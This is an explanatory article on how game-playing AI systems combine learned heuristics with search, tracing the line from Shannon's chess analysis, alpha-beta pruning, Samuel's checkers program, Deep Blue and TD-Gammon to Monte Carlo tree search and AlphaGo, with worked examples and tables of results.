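# Learned heuristics and large-scale search in expert-level AI systems

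## Search, learned judgement and how playing strength is measured

Many of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that first matched or beat human experts combine learned heuristics with large-scale search. A heuristic is a quick, fallible rule or learned estimate that judges how promising an option is without working out all its consequences. Search means working through possible sequences of future steps and comparing where they lead before choosing one. Chess programmers worked towards this combination from about 1950. Later systems use it to play Go and poker and to find mathematical proofs, and language models use a looser form of it when they reason at length before answering.

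Researchers disagree about how much of these systems' strength comes from heuristics, how much from search and how much from the training that produced them. The answer bears on where further progress in AI will come from. These contributions are easiest to examine separately in board games, because the rules determine which moves are possible and who has won.

### Why complete search is impossible

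A game tree is a diagram of all the positions that players can reach from the current one, move by move. Its branching factor is the typical number of legal moves in a position. Chess has no chance or hidden information, and its rules force every game to end, so each position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. A computer could in principle work out the result by following every line of play to its end and working backwards.

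The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) how long a machine would take to search every line of play. With about 30 legal moves in a position, one move by White and one by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position is also impractical. There are fewer positions than lines of play, since different orders of moves can lead to the same position, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) still puts the number at about 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go.

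Go is harder to search than chess because its game tree is wider and deeper. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper on the Go program AlphaGo, approximates the number of possible move sequences as b^d, where b is the branching factor and d is the length of a game in half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side). It takes b as 35 and d as 80 for chess, and b as 250 and d as 150 for Go, which gives about 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go. Even a computer a thousand times faster can extend a complete search by only about two half-moves in chess and little more than one in Go.

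### Judgement at the point where search stops

A practical program therefore has to stop early and estimate. A value function takes a position and estimates the expected result, for example as a probability of winning. Exact value functions exist for a few games. In Nim, where players remove matches from piles, a short binary calculation shows whether the player to move is winning. Nobody knows such a formula for chess, so Shannon proposed a rough one. It counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each of several pawn weaknesses, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. Shannon gave these weights as illustrations, and later programs learned theirs from data.

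Minimax is the rule that joins such estimates to search. It assumes that each side picks the move that is best for itself. The player to move therefore values each option by the worst position to which the opponent can steer the game, then takes the option whose worst case is highest. Suppose a player has two moves, A and B, and a value function gives these chances of winning:

| Move | Estimate before search | After one reply | After the other reply | Minimax value |
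|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At first sight A is better. Looking one reply ahead reverses the choice, because after A a competent opponent heads for the position worth 0.20, while after B the opponent can do no better than 0.45. But 0.20 and 0.45 are also estimates from the same value function, made one step further on. If the position scored at 0.20 were really worth 0.65, move A would be worth 0.65 and the search would have led the player to reject the better move. A deeper search relies on estimates of later positions, until it reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the result.

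Where the search stops also matters. Shannon pointed out that a count of pieces is meaningless in the middle of an exchange, because a player who has just captured a queen is a queen ahead only until the opponent recaptures. Such estimates are usable only in quiet positions, so a program has to follow captures and checks until the position settles.

A value function saves work by cutting the tree short, and a policy does so by making it narrower. A policy is a function that gives each available move a probability of being chosen. The probabilities it assigns before any search has examined the moves are the prior. The savings from a narrower tree multiply with each half-move. In chess, with 35 moves at every turn, looking four half-moves ahead means about 1.5 million final positions. A search that follows only the five most probable moves at each turn has 625, and with 1.5 million it could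 look almost nine half-moves ahead.

A narrow search risks missing strong moves. If the policy in the example gave a tiny probability to the reply that leads to 0.20, a narrow search would never examine that reply and would play A. Shannon warned of this risk, noting that a move that leaves a piece open to capture looks bad at a glance but is frequently very strong.

### How human chess players choose

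The strongest human chess players play well even though they cannot examine thousands of positions. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the Dutch psychologist de Groot (1978, first published in Dutch in 1946) gave players a position and asked them to choose a move while thinking aloud. They included five grandmasters, among them the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, and five experts, who were strong players a class or more below. On average, the grandmasters mentioned 35.0 moves and the experts 30.8, and their deepest lines ran to 6.8 and 6.6 half-moves. The quality of the chosen moves differed far more, at 8.2 for the grandmasters and 5.2 for the experts on de Groot's scale. Four of the five grandmasters chose a move that would almost certainly have won, and none of the experts did.

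De Groot concluded that the difference was in what the players saw before they began to calculate. A grandmaster recognises a familiar type of position, which suggests what to look for. Memory experiments support this. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed three players positions from real games for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the board. From middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, a master placed about 16 correctly, a good amateur about eight and a beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage vanished. Chase and Simon proposed that masters store a position as a handful of familiar groups, or chunks, of four or five pieces each.

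The study had only three subjects, though its result for real positions matched de Groot's earlier findings. Its result for random boards needed a small correction. A 1996 meta-analysis by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, found that experts keep a slight but robust advantage on random boards too, probably because random placement produces some familiar groups of pieces by chance.

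De Groot's finding about search has held up less neatly. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that five players a side were too few to reveal a difference in depth. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave the same position to 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels, and obtained these averages:

| Level | Positions examined | Average depth (half-moves) | Different first moves considered |
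|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 58.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Experts | 58.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Class A | 56.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Class B | 33.9 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The masters looked deeper on average than the weakest group, which partly supports Holding. They also considered fewer first moves than the class A players, as the pattern-recognition account predicts. The differences in the number of positions searched were not statistically significant, and individuals ranged from 4 positions to 177. Gobet argued that the two accounts are compatible. *Expertise in Complex Decision Making* (2011), a later replication, found that grandmasters and international masters search faster than weaker players, but still supported de Groot's overall conclusions. Skilled players therefore search a few dozen positions, which they select by recognising patterns.

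### Two meanings of "human-like"

Calling a program's heuristics human-like may mean that the program learned them from human examples. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's first policy this way, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, to predict the move a human had played. It predicted correctly in 57.0% of the positions it had not seen.

The phrase can also mean that a heuristic works like intuition, whatever its source, by picking out a few promising moves immediately and without calculation. AlphaZero, a later program from the same company, DeepMind, learned chess entirely from games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless called its search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach", because it examined 80 thousand positions a second while the conventional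 chess program Stockfish examined 70 million. This usage fits de Groot's account of intuition as the product of past experience that a player can apply without remembering where it came from. Under that definition, the experience need not consist of other people's games.

AlphaZero was far more selective than Stockfish, but it still relied on search to an extent that no human could. At a minute a move, its rate comes to 4.8 million positions for each decision, whereas Gobet's masters examined 58 in about eleven minutes.

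The distinction between the two meanings matters for any claim about what human knowledge contributes. AlphaGo's policy is evidence that a program can learn a useful heuristic by imitating experts, while AlphaZero is evidence that it can learn one without imitation, at least where the rules of a game let it generate its own experience.

### Training compute and test-time compute

Developers use training compute once, to produce the trained system. The system then uses test-time compute on each decision or problem. The two amounts can differ greatly. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, to generate practice games and 64 newer TPUs to train the network on those games. In matches, the finished program ran on four TPUs with a minute for each move.

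Programs can use search during training as well as in play. AlphaZero searched before every move of its practice games, so much of its training computation went to search. A program that plays instantly after training may owe its quick judgement to a great deal of earlier search. Chase and Simon similarly described how, with years of practice, people come to do by fast perception what they once did by slow, deliberate reasoning.

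Training compute and test-time compute can partly substitute for each other, as Jones (2021) found with the board game Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones's explanation is that test-time compute has to improve play only in the current position, whereas training has to improve it across all the positions that might arise. Comparing two systems by only one kind of compute can therefore be misleading.

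### The Elo scale

Most of the evidence on game-playing programs comes as Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess. The difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a win counting 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. For a difference of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. The stronger player should score some 76 points from 100 games. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Equal ratings give 0.50, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91.

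The International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses printed tables for its official calculations, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* gives the formula as a close approximation to them. Real results differ somewhat from the formula. Among the games analysed in ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, favourites rated exactly 400 points above their opponents scored 88.2% over 836 games, while the formula predicts 91%.

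Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction, and a rating from a tournament among Go programs has no fixed relation to one from human chess. In chess, Plaat puts a beginner at around 800, a mid-level player at 1600 and a professional at 2400. If a program wins every game, its score gives no finite rating difference, so FIDE (2023) uses a notional 800 points for perfect scores. Frequent draws make rating differences smaller. A program that wins ten games of a hundred and draws the rest scores 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 points.

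Elo ratings also assume that strength is transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a counterexample. Three players who each always choose a different sign would have equal ratings, so the ratings would predict an even contest between any two of them, although the same player would win every time. A player with a high average rating can therefore still be weak against one style of opponent.

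A program's rating also depends on how much computation it uses for each move. Silver and colleagues allowed about five seconds a move when they rated AlphaGo against other Go programs, and Jones found that the same trained Hex network played better with a larger search tree. An Elo rating for such a system therefore describes the trained network together with its hardware and time limit.

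## Chess, checkers and backgammon programs, 1950 to 1997

Early chess programmers could have a program search every move to a shallow depth or only selected moves more deeply. Shannon named these approaches type A and type B in 1950. A type A program examines every sequence of legal moves to a fixed depth, then applies its value function, which chess programmers usually call an evaluation function. A type B program examines only the moves that look worth exploring, and follows forcing lines such as checks and captures until the position settles.

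Shannon expected selective (type B) programs to play better than exhaustive (type A) ones. Looking three moves ahead for each side gives about a billion positions, so a type A machine that evaluated one position every microsecond would need more than 16 minutes for each move, and would still play weakly because it looked only three moves ahead. A chess master in one of de Groot's experiments had considered only 44 positions. Shannon's type B design imitated this selectivity. One function tested whether a position was stable enough to evaluate, and another scored how much each move deserved exploration, with high scores for checks, captures and attacks. The required score rose with depth, so the program would look at all its own first moves but only at the more forceful continuations.

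The first working programs seemed to support Shannon's view. According to lecture notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a type A program at Los Alamos took 12 minutes to look four half-moves ahead on a simplified six-by-six board, and beat weak players. A type B program on an IBM 704 computer looked equally far ahead in full chess in eight minutes and played like a passable amateur. Its author, Alex Bernstein of IBM, had it follow only seven moves at each level, which gives about 2,400 final positions instead of the roughly 800,000 in a full search. The IBM machine's clock also ran about four times as fast, so the two programs can't be compared directly.

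### Alpha-beta pruning

A technique called alpha-beta pruning removed much of the case against type A. It skips parts of the game tree that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The evaluation function would give these scores, in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Minimax value |
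|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +6 | +5 | −2 |
| C | +2 | 0 | +7 | 0 |

The program starts with move A and evaluates all three replies. Black would choose the one worth +1, so White can be sure of at least +1. The first reply to B scores −2, so Black can hold White to −2 or less after B, and the program drops B without evaluating the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +2, so C could still be better than A. The second scores 0, which rules C out, and the program skips the third. It has evaluated six positions instead of nine and chosen A, as full minimax would.

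In a deeper tree, the program keeps two bounds. Alpha is the score the player to move can already guarantee, and beta is the score the opponent can already limit that player to. Once the search shows that a position's value lies outside the range between them, the program stops examining it.

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it had looked first at the reply to C that scores 0, it would have needed only five evaluations. If it had tried B, then C, then A, and left Black's best reply until last each time, it would have needed all nine. With b moves in every position and an even depth of n half-moves, a full search evaluates b^n final positions. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta needs only 2b^(n/2) − 1, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. For 40 moves and a depth of six, the wiki's page *Alpha Beta* gives 127,999 positions instead of 4,096,000,000. A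 well-ordered search can therefore look about twice as far ahead in the same time. Later programs searched trees within about 50% of the smallest possible size.

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought of alpha-beta in 1956, at a workshop where Bernstein was presenting his chess program. Mathematical analysis of the method followed in the 1970s. *The historical development of computer chess and its impact on artificial intelligence* (1997) reports that this analysis includes a proof that alpha-beta always returns either the same move as full minimax or one of equal value.

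Because of this guarantee, an alpha-beta program uses its quick guess about which moves are good only to decide which to try first. A bad guess slows the search but doesn't change the answer, whereas a type B program that misjudges a strong move never examines it and may lose the game as a result. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, type B remained the more popular approach until the 1970s, when faster computers and more efficient search made type A programs stronger. The winning programs still kept some of Shannon's selectivity, such as following captures beyond the normal depth.

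### Samuel's checkers program

Shannon had also noted that a chess machine would not learn from its mistakes, and suggested a second program that adjusted the weights in the evaluation function according to results. Arthur Samuel of IBM built such a system for checkers, or draughts, and described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program normally looked at least three half-moves ahead, and went further when captures were pending. It scored the positions it reached by adding up board features, each multiplied by a weight, and applied minimax to the scores.

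Samuel's checkers program learned in two ways. In rote learning, it stored positions from its games together with their scores from search. When a three-half-move search ended at a stored position, the stored score already included three more half-moves, so the program in effect searched six half-moves ahead. In the second method, which Samuel called generalization, the program compared its direct estimate of a position with the score from search, then adjusted the weights in its evaluation function to bring the two closer. Researchers now call this bootstrapping, because the program learns from its own later estimates. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) places Samuel's program at the start of the line that leads to AlphaGo, since it already combined search with a value function learned through self-play.

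After eight to ten hours of machine time, Samuel's checkers program could play better than he could, though he was not a master. It had started with the rules, a list of possibly relevant features and what he called a sense of direction, which included the information that having more pieces is good. A later version scored combinations of features and learned from published expert games, but Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it still could not outplay masters.

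Samuel later judged his checkers program more harshly. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), a draft epilogue to the work, he wrote that the first version's weight-learning had soon reached a plateau. Even players below master level had found ways to lead the later version into positions it handled very badly. He added that without a good evaluation, a program has to search many paths to great depth.

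### Deep Blue

IBM's chess machine Deep Blue combined very fast search with a handwritten evaluation function. It grew out of Chiptest, which Feng-hsiung Hsu, Thomas Anantharaman and Murray Campbell built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. BYTE magazine's *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* (1997) put Chiptest's speed at 50,000 positions a second. Chiptest could beat many other programs at that speed, but it could not come close to beating a world champion. Deep Blue was about 4,000 times as fast.

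The 1997 version of Deep Blue was a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, 16 per node. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the speed of one chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The designers' Hot Chips conference slides give an average of 200 million for the whole system, about a fifth of the chips' combined capacity. Alpha-beta search is hard to divide among processors because the scores from one branch determine what the program can skip in another.

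At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could search 36 billion positions in three minutes, the time allowed here for one move. With 40 legal moves in each position and perfect move ordering, the alpha-beta formula implies that this is enough for a full search 12 half-moves deep, but not 13. Deep Blue also searched forcing lines beyond this depth.

According to the slides, the designers treated speed as secondary to fitting everything on one chip. This included every evaluation term found in chess books and extra terms for every known weakness of computer players. The team also left a way to add terms through external hardware if new weaknesses appeared. Hsu wrote that a much faster chip was possible in theory but seemed too risky in the time left before the 1997 match.

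Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. Engineers and grandmasters then improved the machine's hardware and added chess knowledge, and it won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½. This was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world chess champion in a match. Because both the hardware and the chess knowledge changed, it is impossible to tell from the two results how much the added knowledge contributed.

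### TD-Gammon

Backgammon has too many possibilities per turn for the deep search used in chess programs. Players roll dice, and each of the 21 possible rolls allows about 20 legal moves, which makes several hundred possibilities per half-move. Gerald Tesauro of IBM therefore put most of the computation into training the evaluation function. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the resulting program. TD-Gammon's evaluation function was a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. From a board position, the network estimated each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon, which counts double.

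TD-Gammon learned by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the one that follows it. After each half-move, the program changed the weights by this rule:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × the sum, for k from 1 to t, of λ^(t−k) × ∇Y(k)

In this formula, w(t) denotes the network's weights at step t, and Y(t) is its estimate for the position at that step. The learning rate α is a small number that limits the size of each weight change. The gradient ∇Y(k) measures how a small change in each weight would have altered the estimate at step k. λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches.

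Suppose the network gives White a 0.60 chance of winning, and 0.70 one half-move later. The difference of 0.10 suggests that the first estimate was too low, so the rule changes the weights to raise it slightly. If λ is 0.7, the rule also corrects the estimate one step earlier, but 0.7 times as strongly, and the one before that 0.49 times as strongly. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, and over many games its influence spreads back to earlier positions.

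TD-Gammon's network chose the moves for both sides in its training games. It started with random weights, and its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games it had learned basic tactics. A network given only the positions of the pieces and trained on 200,000 games roughly matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. TD-Gammon also received Neurogammon's hand-designed features as input, and became far stronger than both Neurogammon and the network without those features. Its strength came partly from self-play and partly from human knowledge about which features of the board matter.

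From version 2.0, TD-Gammon also searched two half-moves deep, which took the opponent's possible rolls and replies into account. Its results against world-class players were:

| Version | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

These series are short for a game with dice, and version 2.0 had much more training than 1.0 as well as deeper search. Expert analysis gives firmer evidence of the program's strength. Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played the 40 games against version 2.1, judged it within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, analysed dozens of its games and wrote that "its positional judgment is far better than mine". Woolsey contrasted it with chess computers, which were strong where a player could calculate and weak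 where the position was vague. TD-Gammon erred mainly in technical endings, where humans could calculate the better play. Tesauro expected one more half-move of search to remove many of these errors.

TD-Gammon played well even though its estimates of a position's value were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and good moves often differ by less than that. Tesauro attributed this to the similarity of the positions being compared, which are all one move away from the current position. The network's estimates for them are off by about the same amount, so it still ranks them correctly.

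### Simulated playouts

Search could still improve this learned judgement a great deal. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, written in 1996, Tesauro and Galperin (2025) tested a program that played out the rest of the game many times for each legal move, with random dice and a fixed player choosing the moves for both sides. It then picked the move with the best average result. The computation needed for these playouts grows in proportion to their length, whereas the computation needed to search the full tree multiplies with every extra half-move.

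A decision could still require about a million moves by the fixed player, so Tesauro and Galperin used a parallel supercomputer. For the slower networks they stopped each playout after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. They measured the average number of points that each player's choices lost per move on about 800 test positions:

| Fixed player | Loss without playouts | Loss with playouts | Reduction factor |
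|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Simple network | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 |
| Simple network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 3.9 |
| Small TD-trained network | 0.0152 | 0.00318 | 4.8 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 0.0120 | 0.00181 | 6.6 |

With playouts, the simple network played about as well as TD-Gammon did without look-ahead. In full games against TD-Gammon, playouts cut the network's average loss from 0.52 points a game to 0.01. Extra computation during play made up for a much weaker evaluation function. Better players also gained proportionally more from playouts, so search and a good evaluation function reinforced each other.

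TD-Gammon's usual search of two half-moves reduced its loss only to 0.00843. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best humans would lose 0.005 to 0.006, which would make TD-Gammon with playouts superhuman. They advised treating the program's figure with some suspicion, because the test was graded using playouts by the same network. The thorough version of the playouts took 65 seconds a move on 32 processors, too slow for normal play, but a faster version took 18 seconds and lost only 0.00269.

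### Why the chess approach failed in Go

By 1997 the strongest chess and backgammon programs appeared to draw their strength from different sources. BYTE described Deep Blue's progress as growth in brute force, while its designers stressed the chess knowledge on their chips. The UC Irvine notes from that spring record that programmers were still arguing about type A and type B. Tesauro presented TD-Gammon as a radically different approach, which spent its computation on training instead of deep search, but he doubted that the method would transfer easily. Dice had helped by exposing the network to varied positions, whereas a program that trains against itself in chess or Go may keep repeating a narrow range of play. Simple rules about individual points on the board were also enough to beat human beginners at backgammon, but in chess and Go the value of a piece depends much more on the pieces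 around it.

Go was difficult both to search and to evaluate. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so a search of Deep Blue's 36 billion positions would reach a depth of only eight half-moves, even with perfect move ordering. A deeper search would not have been enough, because nobody could write a good evaluation function. All stones in Go are alike, so there is no equivalent of counting a queen as nine pawns, and whether a group of stones survives may depend on a fight that lasts dozens of moves. Learning the function was also difficult, since few positions came with expert judgements to train on. Plaat recalls that games researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate to be useful, and that many master's theses seemed to confirm this.

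Playouts that continue to the end of a game avoid this problem because the rules determine the result, so the program needs no evaluation function. In Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon test, even playouts with random moves cut a random player's errors by 60%.

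## Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo, 2006 to 2016

Playouts alone brought Go programs only to weak amateur level. A program that chooses the move with the best average result overrates moves that work only if the opponent replies badly. Suppose a move wins after 19 of the opponent's 20 possible replies and loses after the other one. With random replies, the move wins 95% of its playouts, but a competent opponent will find the reply that refutes it. Running more playouts does not help, because the replies are still random.

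Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) reduces this error by using the results of earlier playouts to choose better moves for both sides in later ones. The computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced it to Go in 2006. In 2015 AlphaGo, which combined MCTS with neural networks, became the first program to beat a professional on the full-size board without a handicap.

### The four steps of MCTS

The program builds a game tree in memory that at first contains only the current position. It then runs thousands of simulations, each of which has four steps:

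1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in the tree. At each position it prefers moves that have done well so far or that it has seldom tried.
2. Expansion: when it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. Evaluation: it estimates the result from that position. The early Go programs did this with a playout to the end of the game.
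4. Backup: it returns along the path it took and updates two numbers for each move on it, the count of simulations and their average result.

A move that has won three of its four simulations has an average of 0.75. If it loses the fifth, its average falls to 0.60, and the program is less likely to select it next time. In the trap example, the refuting reply soon has better results for the opponent than the other 19 replies. The program therefore selects it more and more often, and the average for the trap falls from 0.95 towards zero.

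The selection step has to balance playing the moves that look best against testing moves whose value is uncertain. *AlphaGo is born*, a blog post from January 2016, traces this part of MCTS to the mathematics of multi-armed bandits, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. With unlimited simulations, the averages converge on the minimax values and the program plays perfectly, but this is not guaranteed with the number of simulations that fits into one move.

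MCTS is a selective search, like Shannon's type B, but it does not permanently rule out unpromising moves. It gives them few simulations at first and can return to them later. Plaat recalls that this selectivity upset researchers who had grown up with minimax and believed a program must try every move, because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. MCTS deliberately skipped moves and still worked much better than minimax in Go. Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* points out that MCTS can also search one line much deeper than others, whereas Deep Blue had to finish one depth before starting the next.

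### The limit at strong amateur level

Go players measure differences in strength by handicap stones, extra stones that the weaker player places on the board before the game. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective from 2026, reports that MCTS programs matched experienced amateurs and could beat top professionals with a four-stone handicap. The University of Alberta's course notes, *AlphaGo*, report that the programs still lost with three stones. In 2014 Coulom guessed that a win without a handicap might take another ten years.

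These programs already used policies trained on expert games to narrow the search and choose moves in the playouts. But the policies only added up scores for simple features, such as small patterns of stones. Silver and colleagues also describe evaluation by playouts as frequently inaccurate. In their tests, they fixed the Elo scale by giving Fan Hui, the European champion, his existing rating of 2,908. On that scale, GnuGo, which used older methods, had a rating of 431. Among the MCTS programs, the open-source Pachi had 1,298 and the commercial Crazy Stone 1,929.

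### AlphaGo's policies and value network

AlphaGo kept MCTS and gave it much better heuristics. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, describes it as a combination of existing methods from supervised learning, reinforcement learning and search, with a lot of careful engineering. Its developers trained four components:

| Component | Training data | What it learned | Use in a match |
|---|---|---|---|
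| Human-trained policy | 28.4 million positions from strong players' games | To predict the human's move | Supplies the prior |
| Playout policy | 8 million positions from human games | To predict the human's move very quickly | Plays games to the end |
| Self-play policy | About 1.3 million games against earlier versions | To win | None |
| Value network | 30 million positions from separate self-play games | To predict the winner | Evaluates positions |

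The human-trained policy, the self-play policy and the value network are convolutional neural networks, a type developed for images. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board, so later layers can respond to larger patterns. Training the human-trained policy took about three weeks on 50 graphics chips (GPUs). Once trained, it took about 3 milliseconds to suggest a move and predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time. The playout policy, a simple pattern matcher, took 2 microseconds but predicted the human's move only 24.2% of the time.

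The networks' inputs also contained some human knowledge. Besides the stones and recent moves, they included facts that Go players find useful, such as how many empty points adjoin each group and whether a common capturing sequence, called a ladder, works. When Silver and colleagues removed these extra inputs from the policy network, that version of AlphaGo won only 34% of its games against the standard one.

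The self-play policy started as a copy of the human-trained policy. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from adapting to a single opponent. After each game, the training program changed the weights in proportion to

z × ∇ log p(a|s).

Here p(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to move a, which it played in position s. The gradient ∇ is the direction to change the weights to make that move more likely. The result z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A win therefore raises the probability of every move the winner made, including its mistakes. Over many games, mistakes appear more often in losses, so their probability falls.

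After a day of this training on 50 GPUs, the self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained policy, a lead of more than 240 Elo points. Without using search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

An 11% win rate against Pachi often appears beside this 85%. Dean attributes it to AlphaGo's own human-trained policy, but Silver and colleagues report it for an earlier network that learned only from human games. AlphaGo's human-trained policy won 55% of its games against Pachi, which ran 400,000 simulations a move in that test. Much of the improvement from 11% to 85% therefore came from better imitation of human players, before self-play began.

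### Learning to evaluate a Go position

The value network had to judge a Go position without playing it out, a task programmers had failed to code by hand. People can do this, and Eric Jang, an engineer who had rebuilt AlphaGo, notes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026) that human players stop dozens of moves before the formal end, and perhaps 100 in high-level play, once both agree on who has won.

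DeepMind first tried to train the network on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million separate games and took one position from each. In each game, the human-trained policy played up to a random point, the program made one random move, and the self-play policy finished the game. The network was trained on the position after the random move, paired with the game's final result. With this data, the errors were 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

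The value network estimated the result of a position almost as accurately as playouts by the self-play policy, with 15,000 times less computation. The self-play policy was too slow for playouts during a match, but it still affected AlphaGo's play because the value network was trained on its games.

### How AlphaGo chose which moves to search

At each position in the tree, AlphaGo selected the move with the highest value of

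Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

- Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 (every one lost) to +1 (every one won) for the player to move.
- P is the move's prior, the probability that the human-trained policy gives it.
- N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position and continued with any of its moves.
- n is the number of those that continued with this move.
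- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. In the Fan Hui match it was 5.

The term after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and few simulations. Each time the program tries a move, n rises and that move's bonus shrinks, while the bonuses of the other moves grow slowly with √N. The prior largely determines where simulations go early in the search, and the measured results in Q largely determine it later.

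When a simulation reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluated the position in two ways and mixed them:

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

In this formula v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one playout (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), and λ is the weight of the playout, which AlphaGo set to 0.5. If the value network gave a position +0.30, the mixed value was 0.65 after a winning playout and −0.35 after a losing one. Single playouts are therefore very noisy, and Q becomes reliable only after many simulations.

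AlphaGo added a position to the tree only after about 40 simulations had reached it, to avoid wasting slow network calls. At the end of the search, it played the move with the most simulations, because a high average result may come from a few lucky simulations. If another move had a higher average, AlphaGo searched longer before deciding.

### An illustration: a move that the policy considers very unlikely

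In an invented example, a position has a favourite move with a prior of 0.40 and an untried move with a prior of 0.0001. All N simulations so far have gone to the favourite, and the program gives the untried move the same Q.

Since the Q values are equal, only the bonuses matter. The favourite's bonus is c × 0.40 × √N / (1 + N) and the untried move's is c × 0.0001 × √N / 1. These are equal when 1 + N = 0.40/0.0001 = 4,000, so the untried move gets its first simulation after about 4,000. In a real search, other moves would also get simulations. If all the moves looked equally good, simulations would be divided in proportion to the priors, and the untried move would get its first after about 10,000.

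Now suppose the favourite's average is 0.10 and the new move's first simulation ends in a won playout, for a value of 0.65. With c at 5, the favourite's total is about 0.13 and the new move's is about 0.67, so the next simulation also goes to the new move. If its average settles at 0.30, the new move continues to receive almost every simulation. After about 4,000 more, its count has passed the favourite's, and the program plays it. The tiny prior delayed the move's first simulation but had no practical effect on the final comparison.

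A small change in the numbers can prevent this outcome. If the program had assumed a value of 0.00 for the untried move instead of 0.10, it would have first tried the move after about 48,000 simulations. And if the first playout had been a loss, giving a value of −0.35, the program would not have tried the move again until after more than three million simulations. MCTS can overcome a bad prior, but whether it does so in time depends on how many simulations it can run and on the early results.

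AlphaGo could tolerate a long wait at the current board position. One processor thread ran about 1,000 playouts a second from an empty board, so the 40 threads of the single-machine version could in principle complete 4,000 in a tenth of a second. A position several moves ahead receives only a small share of the simulations, and an unlikely move there may never be explored.

### Why the human-trained policy guided the search better

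The self-play policy was the stronger player, but AlphaGo performed better with the human-trained policy as its prior. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best move.

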